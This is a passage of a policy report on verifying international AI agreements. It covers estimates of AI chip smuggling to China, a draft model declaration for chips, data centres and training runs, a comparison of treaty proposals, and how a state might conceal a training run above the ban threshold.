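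### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Any estimate of the total number of AI chips smuggled into China depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential estimate in June 2025. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The model multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, but each could plausibly sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

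Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends this to the end of 2025 and adds a second method, which starts from publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Their own version of the vendor model gave about 700,000, and they averaged the two sets of simulated results.

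| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, in chips | 2024 | about 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, in H100-equivalents | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, in H100-equivalents | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing capacity would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. At the top of Epoch's range, most of China's capacity would have been smuggled.

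The three estimates are fairly close but not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's vendor model uses several of the same assumptions. If CNAS was badly wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch's list of cases provides much of a check on the estimates.

Estimates based on the list are also uncertain because they depend on what share of smuggling comes to light. The researchers chose a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% for this share, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. A detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while 25% would imply 800,000 and 10% would imply 2 million. Estimating the number of undiscovered nuclear programmes has the same problem. The chip estimates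 at least draw on a market with many sellers, who can advertise fairly openly because selling these chips is legal inside China.

One large entry on the list resembles the IAEA's "material unaccounted for". Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, a gap of about 50,000. Measurement error cannot explain the gap, because chips are counted, but some of the missing chips could have been in storage or on their way to another site. Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached China.

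### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, to China. According to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. The company signed papers saying it would use the servers itself. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly sent there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

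To deceive Super Micro's compliance staff during an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. They later prepared some of the same dummies for inspectors from the US Commerce Department, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one machine to another. Surveillance cameras recorded this. Prosecutors also had encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

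One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two remain allegations.

Most of this evidence came from inside the scheme, and an outside researcher could not have obtained it. Customs statistics would have shown computers going to Southeast Asia, which was accurate but incomplete. But an analyst who knew about the orders could have checked the survey of data centres for somewhere the servers could run. At $26 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion worth of servers needs nearly 100 megawatts of power, plus cooling. Prosecutors say the buyer did not have the capacity to store or use that many machines.

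The dummies also show the risk of relying on appearance in inspections. IAEA inspectors count fuel and also measure its radiation, because a fake fuel rod can look real. The equivalent here would have been to switch on a random sample of the servers.

Later cases follow a similar pattern. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, October 2026) describes a technology executive accused of using false paperwork to send $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

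### Papers, job advertisements and procurement notices

Text sources add details missing from images and customs data, especially what a buyer intends to do with its chips. Chinese universities and military units publish many of their procurement notices, which makes them easier to study than the private telexes from Iran's Physics Research Centre. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a business data company, and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. Military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China.

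Some notices specify the chips requested and their intended use. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a military laboratory that requested sixteen H100 chips in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips instead of buying its own. Sixteen chips are useful for a research project, but a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

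Notices also record what a buyer wanted, which may differ from what it received. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents cannot establish how widely the Chinese military uses American chips. Contracts are better evidence. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in just over six months, often as part of much larger orders. One contract gave the purpose of four chips as a "refined communications management platform", which is too vague to identify their use.

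Technical papers can reveal more about training. In its December 2024 paper on the V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out to about 57 days. Outsiders can check whether such a claim is consistent with the model's size and the speed of the chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, techbuzzchina uses papers and supply-chain data to examine a claim by Meituan, another Chinese company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

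However, many leading developers have stopped publishing such details for commercial reasons. Silence is less of a clue than it was for Flerov in 1942, because most AI companies now leave chip counts out of their papers.

Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. If a little-known company in Inner Mongolia advertised for engineers to keep 20,000 chips running through long training runs, an analyst would have a reason to look for its data centre. But the company might never fill the posts, and a state that wanted secrecy could transfer engineers from existing companies without advertising.

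### Who uses a data centre, and for what

Epoch AI's researchers can often estimate a site's capacity without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 221 megawatts but marks both the owner of its chips and their user, ByteDance, as "speculative". The user can remain uncertain even when better documents are available. For Google's site in Omaha, the researchers had regulatory filings and knew who owned the chips, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still lists Google DeepMind only as a speculative user.

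A survey could correctly locate AI chips and still attribute them to the wrong country's AI industry, mainly because companies rent computing capacity to each other under confidential contracts. These rentals can form long chains. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

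AI developers do not have to be near the chips they use. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home (Fortune (2025)). Customs officers would have seen only a few passengers with computer equipment. Chinese companies' use of cloud services abroad is generally legal under American rules, and the smuggling estimates leave it out. An AI agreement that limited what a state could train would have to count this use.

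Finding out what the chips are doing is even harder, because the same site can run experiments, train a new model or answer questions from the public. The AI data centres in Epoch's survey typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, so even a good estimate of capacity doesn't show how heavily the chips are used. A centrifuge plant can also make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can look for the difference in samples, whereas a computation leaves no material to sample.

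Outsiders sometimes learn a data centre's purpose from people familiar with the project. Citing such people, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them. If DeepSeek later used some of the chips for training, the building would look the same from above.

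## What states could declare about AI, and who could check it

The aerial photographs of xAI's gas turbines had legal consequences because there were permits to compare them with. Most other findings about AI computing have no similar record to be compared with. If a satellite image shows a 200-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, nobody can call it undeclared, because China has never promised to declare its data centres. The IAEA starts from a state's declaration, and an AI inspectorate would need one too.

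Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect outside evidence to play much the same role for AI as for nuclear material. Satellite images and intelligence would make it harder for a state to leave a site out of its declaration, but would seldom show in detail what its computers were running.

### A model declaration

The draft below adapts Article 2 of the Additional Protocol to AI. The thresholds are illustrative.

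| Item | What the state declares | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip stocks | AI chips of each type in the country, and those its companies own or rent abroad | Chip makers' sales records |
| 2. Transfers | Every shipment of more than 100 AI chips in or out, each quarter | The other state's declaration; customs and shipping records |
| 3. Data centres | Location, operator, power and chip count of each site above 10 megawatts | Satellite images; building and generator permits |
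| 4. Training runs | Developer, site, dates and total operations of each run above 10²⁵ operations | Technical papers; released models; staff |
| 5. Chip manufacture | Plants that make AI chips or their memory, and their output | Suppliers' records of machines and materials |
| 6. Research | State-funded work on training methods and AI chips | Scientific papers; procurement notices |
| 7. Plans | Data centres and chip plants approved for the next three years | Applications for grid connections; images of cleared land |

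Sales records would be a good check on chip stocks in some countries and a poor one in others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it could attribute about 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If the United States left a big cloud company's chips out of its declaration, the gap would be obvious. China could hide chips more easily, because Huawei's sales records are in China.

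An inspectorate could also check transfers by using the chips themselves to test where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 4 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 400 kilometres from the server. If Malaysia has declared the chip and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a response that fast, the chip is not in Beijing. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the network might be busy. The check also depends on the chip proving its identity, so that a different chip nearby can't respond in its place.

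Training runs are the hardest item to contradict from outside. The best opportunity comes when a developer releases a model. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or fragment of text, that it learns from. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore took about

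6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

If a developer releases and describes a model, and no state has declared a training run of the size that model required, at least one state's declaration is incomplete. This check would miss a secret project, whose developer would neither release nor describe the model.

Chip manufacture is easier to check because so few companies supply the equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip features, so its delivery records show which countries could have a leading-edge plant. The Chinese company SMIC is a partial exception because it makes AI chips with older machines that more companies can supply.

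The requirement to declare research fits AI less well than it fits nuclear energy. Governments pay for most enrichment research, but companies pay for most frontier AI research. A declaration limited to state-funded work could therefore be accurate and still omit nearly all the important work. The Additional Protocol's weaker duty to report private research would not be enough, and an AI agreement would have to cover the large private laboratories directly.

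### Where to draw the lines

The threshold for declaring data centres should depend partly on what outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the world's 20.2 million chips counted as one H100, they could fill at most about 2,000 sites of that size.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far lower threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft treaty would make states declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The same 20.2 million chips could form more than a million such clusters. Sixteen chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations,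 the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it bans training. The threshold is therefore consistent with the ban, but satellites couldn't check it. Scher and colleagues expect even domestic authorities to struggle to locate clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

A high threshold would let a state spread 90,000 chips over ten sites of 9,000 and declare none of them. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across such scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. To guard against this, the model declaration includes the national total of chips as well as a list of large sites. The state could leave the 90,000 chips off the list but would still have to count them in the total, and sales records could expose a false figure.

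The threshold for training runs would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ within three years to catch equally capable models. In an emergency, their draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the governments in charge must approve the change. Some rule like this seems essential, because an AI agreement could not work with thresholds as old as the Additional Protocol's equipment list.

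### Balancing the books

Inspectors could find some false declarations without outside evidence, because the declared figures must be consistent. Suppose a state declares 400,000 chips in January. During the year it makes 120,000, imports 60,000, exports 10,000 and destroys 20,000. It should have 550,000 in December, but its declared sites and stores hold 535,000. If the missing 15,000 are H100s running at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months.

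The operations can be balanced in a similar way, though less exactly. A site with 50,000 H100s running at 40% could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the state declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations there, the other 6 × 10²⁵ need an explanation. The operator will probably say that it used the chips to answer users' questions or run small experiments, which may well be true.

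*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical ways to check what a state declares about the work its data centres do. Power meters could estimate how much work a data centre did, and devices on its network could record the data passing between chips. Inspectors would then rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

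### What the proposals ask for

Researchers began by borrowing from nuclear arms control. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found several likely similarities between nuclear and AI verification, including the need to restrict both governments and companies and to verify nationwide stocks of dual-use goods. The main difference was that governments cared less about AI risks and would probably be less willing to accept costly checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorted methods by how much they require of the suspected state: those that need little or no access, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for its hardware.

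| Proposal | What states would declare | Other evidence | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Where chips are | Satellites, power use, financial records, whistleblowers | On-site visits and challenge inspections |
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale uses of chips | Sensors, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | The same |
| Harack and colleagues | Computations in data centres | Checks built into hardware, satellites, intelligence | The same, plus joint checks of equipment |
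| Scher and colleagues | Clusters, transfers, chip plants and training runs | National intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Continuous monitoring, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the four and would be much more intrusive than nuclear safeguards. States would submit a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

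Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the measures concern chips already under supervision. Seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. But only two include detecting illegal chip trade, and only two use financial records. The proposals draw more on material accountancy than on the IAEA's trade analysis, even though smuggling is the best-documented way to obtain chips secretly.

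Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their main methods. That is sensible for checking what a known data centre is computing, because photographs are nearly useless for that. Open sources deserve a bigger role in finding unknown data centres, since sensors can't monitor a site where nobody has installed them.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools. It rates a public database of open-source information on AI, modelled on the agency's OSIS, as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates more voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre rate low because they need a central authority with the power to demand them. Outside evidence would therefore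 be easier to collect than the hardware declarations it could be used to check.

### What companies and exporters already report

Some governments already collect parts of the model declaration from companies. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations. Separate EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity and energy use. These duties roughly match items 4 and 3, respectively, but the AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

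California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover unreleased models, but they do not list chips or training runs.

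The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. An outside auditor could confirm a company's chip count, but the accord is about the companies' own safety and gives foreign governments no right to the results.

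On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when foreign customers access models through programming interfaces. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. A separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

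Of these measures, China's register is the most similar to the Additional Protocol's export declarations, although it covers technology more than chips and the reports stay with the Chinese government. Under all these measures, companies or exporters report to a domestic authority or, in the EU, to the Commission, or they answer to their own auditors. No state declares its AI activities to an international body, but a government that already collects these reports would have less work if it agreed to do so.

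### Secrecy

One objection is that declarations could reveal secrets, since armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI and companies guard their training methods closely. The seriousness of this objection depends on what is declared. Anyone can already look up the location and approximate capacity of most of America's largest AI data centres, so declaring them would reveal little. Training code is far more sensitive, so the model declaration covers only who trained a model, where, when and with how many operations.

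Scher and colleagues ask for much more. Their draft requires a report on each larger training run to include all the code and data, although inspectors might have to study these on site. The technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore learn the methods of a French developer that competes with their companies. The IAEA promises its members confidentiality, and few would have signed an agreement that sent their reports straight to Washington and Moscow.

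Nuclear inspections use managed access to protect secrets during visits. At an AI site, the operator could cover screens and labels while inspectors count servers and measure the power supply. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI computers away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can see the computers without seeing the equipment.

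Managed access works less well for finding out what the chips are doing, because a computation leaves nothing to sample. Harack and colleagues suggest cryptography instead:

1. While a computation runs, trusted hardware turns its code and data into a short string of characters, called a commitment. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the data.
2. The operator gives inspectors the string and keeps the data.
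3. If inspectors later have a question, the operator takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure.
4. A computer there recalculates the string. If it matches, the data is the same as before, and the computer runs tests that both sides have agreed on.
5. Inspectors learn only the result, such as whether the training run stayed below the limit.

Some recent chips, including the H100, already have security features that could help with the first step. But Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations, though they might be able to after about five years of serious work. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) still describes such tools as new. In the meantime, a state could declare its hardware fairly safely, but proving how it used that hardware would be riskier.

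A state that declares its data centres also shows rivals where to strike. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because chips are easier to disable when they are all in known places. Their draft permits military action as a last resort against a state that seems to be building superintelligence. After the strikes on Iran's declared enrichment plants, a government might well respond to that clause by keeping a reserve of chips off its list. Declaring the largest sites adds little risk, since a rival's satellites would find them anyway. The risk matters more for small and military sites, where a declaration would add most to what outsiders know.

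### Private owners and rented chips

Companies own most AI chips, and a government can't declare chips it doesn't know about. This problem is more practical than legal. For example, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its private chemical companies comply. Its nuclear regulator also keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay privately owned and have the owners of small clusters move their chips into bigger ones, where the owners could still use the chips remotely.

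Declaration rules are harder to write for rented chips. If a Chinese company trains a model on an American company's chips in Malaysia, each of the three governments could assume that another will report it. The simplest rule would be for Malaysia to declare the chips and for both Malaysia and China to declare the training run. Two governments would then report the same event separately, as exporting and importing states can for nuclear equipment under the Additional Protocol. To declare the run, Malaysia would have to require data centre operators to ask their customers what they were doing.

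### The reluctance of the leading powers

The United States and China have the most to declare, but so far neither has much wish to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If an AI agreement copied the voluntary safeguards that both countries have as nuclear-weapon states, each could exclude the data centres that most concerned the other.

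Treaties between the superpowers are a more encouraging precedent. Under START I, signed in 1991, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Each government gave up some secrecy in exchange for the other's information, and neither had to trust the other or share its views on disarmament.

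In an early stage of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues outline, the United States and China would give each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would also announce the largest training runs in advance. This would cover much of items 3 and 4 without limiting what either country could build. Export licences offer another way to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes inspections, video tours and location checks for chips that the United States sells abroad, as a trial for later agreements. Buyers might accept the checks to get the chips, but an agreement between equals could not rely on such pressure.

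### Who should do the analysis

If governments declared their chips and data centres, someone would have to check the declarations against other evidence. The argument for using an international body is that other states could believe its findings. In 2003 the IAEA examined the Niger documents and the aluminium tubes for itself and told the Security Council that the evidence did not support American claims about them. If only national agencies had examined the evidence, most governments would have had to choose between the American account and Iraq's.

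The case for leaving the checking to rival governments is that they are better at it, since they have their own satellites and agents and a strong motive to find a competitor's secret project. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six main layers of verification, but note that third parties would find its results harder to verify. China would not accept an American finding that it had cheated just because the Americans were sure.

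Scher and colleagues propose that a technical body receive the declarations and that the United States and China also run their own verification efforts. This is probably the only arrangement the two governments would accept, but the draft's rules for suspected sites have a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, the IAEA's Board could demand access to North Korea's waste sites without North Korea's agreement.

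The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its challenge inspections, does the opposite and lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A council of two could let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. The suspected state could then no longer veto an inspection, but states might still rarely request one. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years.

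An international body would also need a way to include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan isn't a member of the IAEA or a party to the NPT, but the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants. Without one, item 5 would be missing its largest entry.

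The main remaining choice would be how much of the declarations rival governments could read. If the technical body kept the details and shared only its findings and unanswered questions, smaller states would have less reason to withhold information. But the United States and China would then have to trust the body's analysts to answer the question both governments care about most, and they would probably do so only if their own intelligence services could check the answer.

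## Whether the same evidence could reveal a secret AI project

Suppose an AI agreement is in force that bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and states submit declarations like the model one. One state decides to cheat. It is a mid-sized industrial country with several commercial data centres, a plant that makes AI chips a few years behind the best, and an AI company that has never built a leading model. An evaluation group like the IAEA's would list the ways the state could obtain a forbidden model and the evidence each would leave. For most of them, the evidence depends on how much hardware the training takes.

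### The size of a forbidden run

An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹, so the run needs

10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 29,000 would draw 38 megawatts, or roughly 40 with cooling.

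Better hardware would make the project smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are rated about 2.5 times as fast, so about 12,000 would be enough. At the efficiency of the Stargate site in Abilene, they would need about 23 megawatts. The Chinese chips at Huawei's Horinger site would need about 60 megawatts for the same work. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could also reduce the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in that format, twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who could train in it and still use 40% of that speed would need only about 15,000 H100s.

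Training runs at the current frontier probably use much more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish the figure, but the size of their data centres indicates how large a run could be. Colossus 2, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. To match such a run in secret, a state would have to hide a site that uses nearly a gigawatt of power.

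Proposed treaties disagree about where to draw the line. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a level above which training would be illegal, and the highest level is a thousand times the lowest:

| Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the servers | Proposals with a ban at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1 |
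| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW | 0 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | 2 |

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so they could help enforce a ban with a threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would be little use for the two stricter bans, which have lower thresholds.

Chip counts are too imprecise to help detect any of the smaller runs. The 29,000 chips are 0.14% of the world's 20.2 million, and nobody knows the world total that precisely. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted one company's chips. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 34 forbidden runs. The estimate of chips smuggled to China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the difference is enough for 45 such runs.

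The problem will probably get worse, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the percentage error stays the same, the number of chips that could go missing unnoticed will more than triple every year. An analyst looking for 29,000 chips therefore has to notice a particular shipment or building rather than a gap in a national total.

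### Four paths to a forbidden model

The hypothetical state could import the chips, make them, take over chips already in the country, or skip most of the training by copying someone else's model.

| Path | What the state needs | Indicators | Follow-up that would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | About 3,600 servers, a building and 40 MW | Orders from a firm with no data centre; mismatched trade figures; an unexplained substation | Visit the declared destination, check serial numbers and switch on a random sample |
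| Domestic chips | A chip plant, memory and a building | More memory than the declared chips could use; an odd failure rate | Count the rejected chips and compare them with the materials delivered |
| Repurposed data centre | Chips it has already declared, for 100 days | Customers who lose service; power use that no longer follows the working day | Check a sealed record of the site's traffic and rerun samples of its declared work |
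| Stolen or copied model | A way in, or a download, and a disk drive | Alerts at the developer; products better than the state's declared training could explain | Compare the suspect model with the original |

At eight chips and $300,000 per server, the imported hardware would cost about $1.1 billion and weigh around 470 tonnes. A state might still be able to hide it, since the servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than twice as much. Inspectors would have one advantage over the prosecutors in that case, because the state would be in breach if the servers were not at their declared destination, whatever the chips were computing.

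Few states could take the domestic path, because few can make AI chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates even China's output at 1–4% of the American supply chain's in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, and expects no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. But even a small industry can hide a project of this size by overstating how many of its chips fail testing. Suppose the invented state's plant makes 400,000 chips a year and reports that half of them fail. If only 43% fail, it has 28,000 unreported working chips. This gap resembles the measurement error in a plutonium plant, except that inspectors could ask to see the rejected chips. They could also count deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, because every working chip needs a fixed amount and only a few companies make it.

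Outside evidence is weakest for a data centre that the state has already declared. The building, the chips and the power line are all legal, and the state only has to change what the chips do for a few months. A government could also order several companies to hand over their chips. Epoch AI estimates that pooling computing power in the United States this way would, by itself, bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Customers would notice if their service got worse, but that would be weak evidence of a secret project because chip shortages have many causes.

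Inspectors would need equipment inside a site like this to check it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of the cluster, to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The tap computes a short fingerprint of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the matching data, which a secure facility checks without revealing it. The taps cover only the wires, so guards would also have to search people, since someone could carry out a finished model on a disk.

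A stolen model leaves inspectors almost nothing to find, because most of the evidence is at the offices of the developer it was taken from. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, and monitored its staff for unusual behaviour, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. An AI developer with similar rules might detect a theft within days. If it missed the theft, the first sign could be a rival product that performs suspiciously well. If a project used weights that the original developer had published, there would be no theft to detect.

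A state that wants to cheat will look for the path that inspectors cover worst. Good trade data would make importing chips riskier, but it might just push the state towards repurposing its own data centres or towards theft. The nuclear equivalent of a repurposed data centre is a misused reactor, which the IAEA handles through inspections at the reactor rather than open sources.

### Published estimates of detection

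No published estimate gives a well-tested probability that outsiders would detect a secret AI project. The boldest figures come from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, trace old ones through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

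The 98.5% is the share of chips that the two governments could find, not the chance of finding a hidden project. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for ten runs of 10²⁶ operations at once if they were all hidden in one place. This is acceptable under Plan A, which treats AI as a race, because the lawful side has about 65 times as many chips and the hidden project should fall behind. Under a fixed ban on models above a certain size, the same estimate would count as a failure. The blog's author also helped write parts of the scenario, so the article is a supporter's explanation, not an independent check.

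Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They judge that outsiders would find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but that a state could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000. They put the largest possible hidden cluster at roughly a million chips, since about that many might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Part of their evidence comes from a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample included very few small sites, and none of the owners was trying to fool the program.

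*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be hard to spot once it was running, but outsiders might notice the ships needed to install and maintain it. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary factory building easier still, since lorries and workers arrive at factories every day. Power use need not reveal a site either. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state with that technology might run a large cluster without using the public grid.

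Nuclear history gives some grounds for optimism. Baker's review of nuclear arms control found no known major failures in the most developed verification systems. The IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but in each case the state gave up its weapons programme or outsiders discovered it before the state had a weapon. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could use similar methods against secret AI projects, including informants, intercepted messages and sting operations against chip owners who might rent to them, but warns that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

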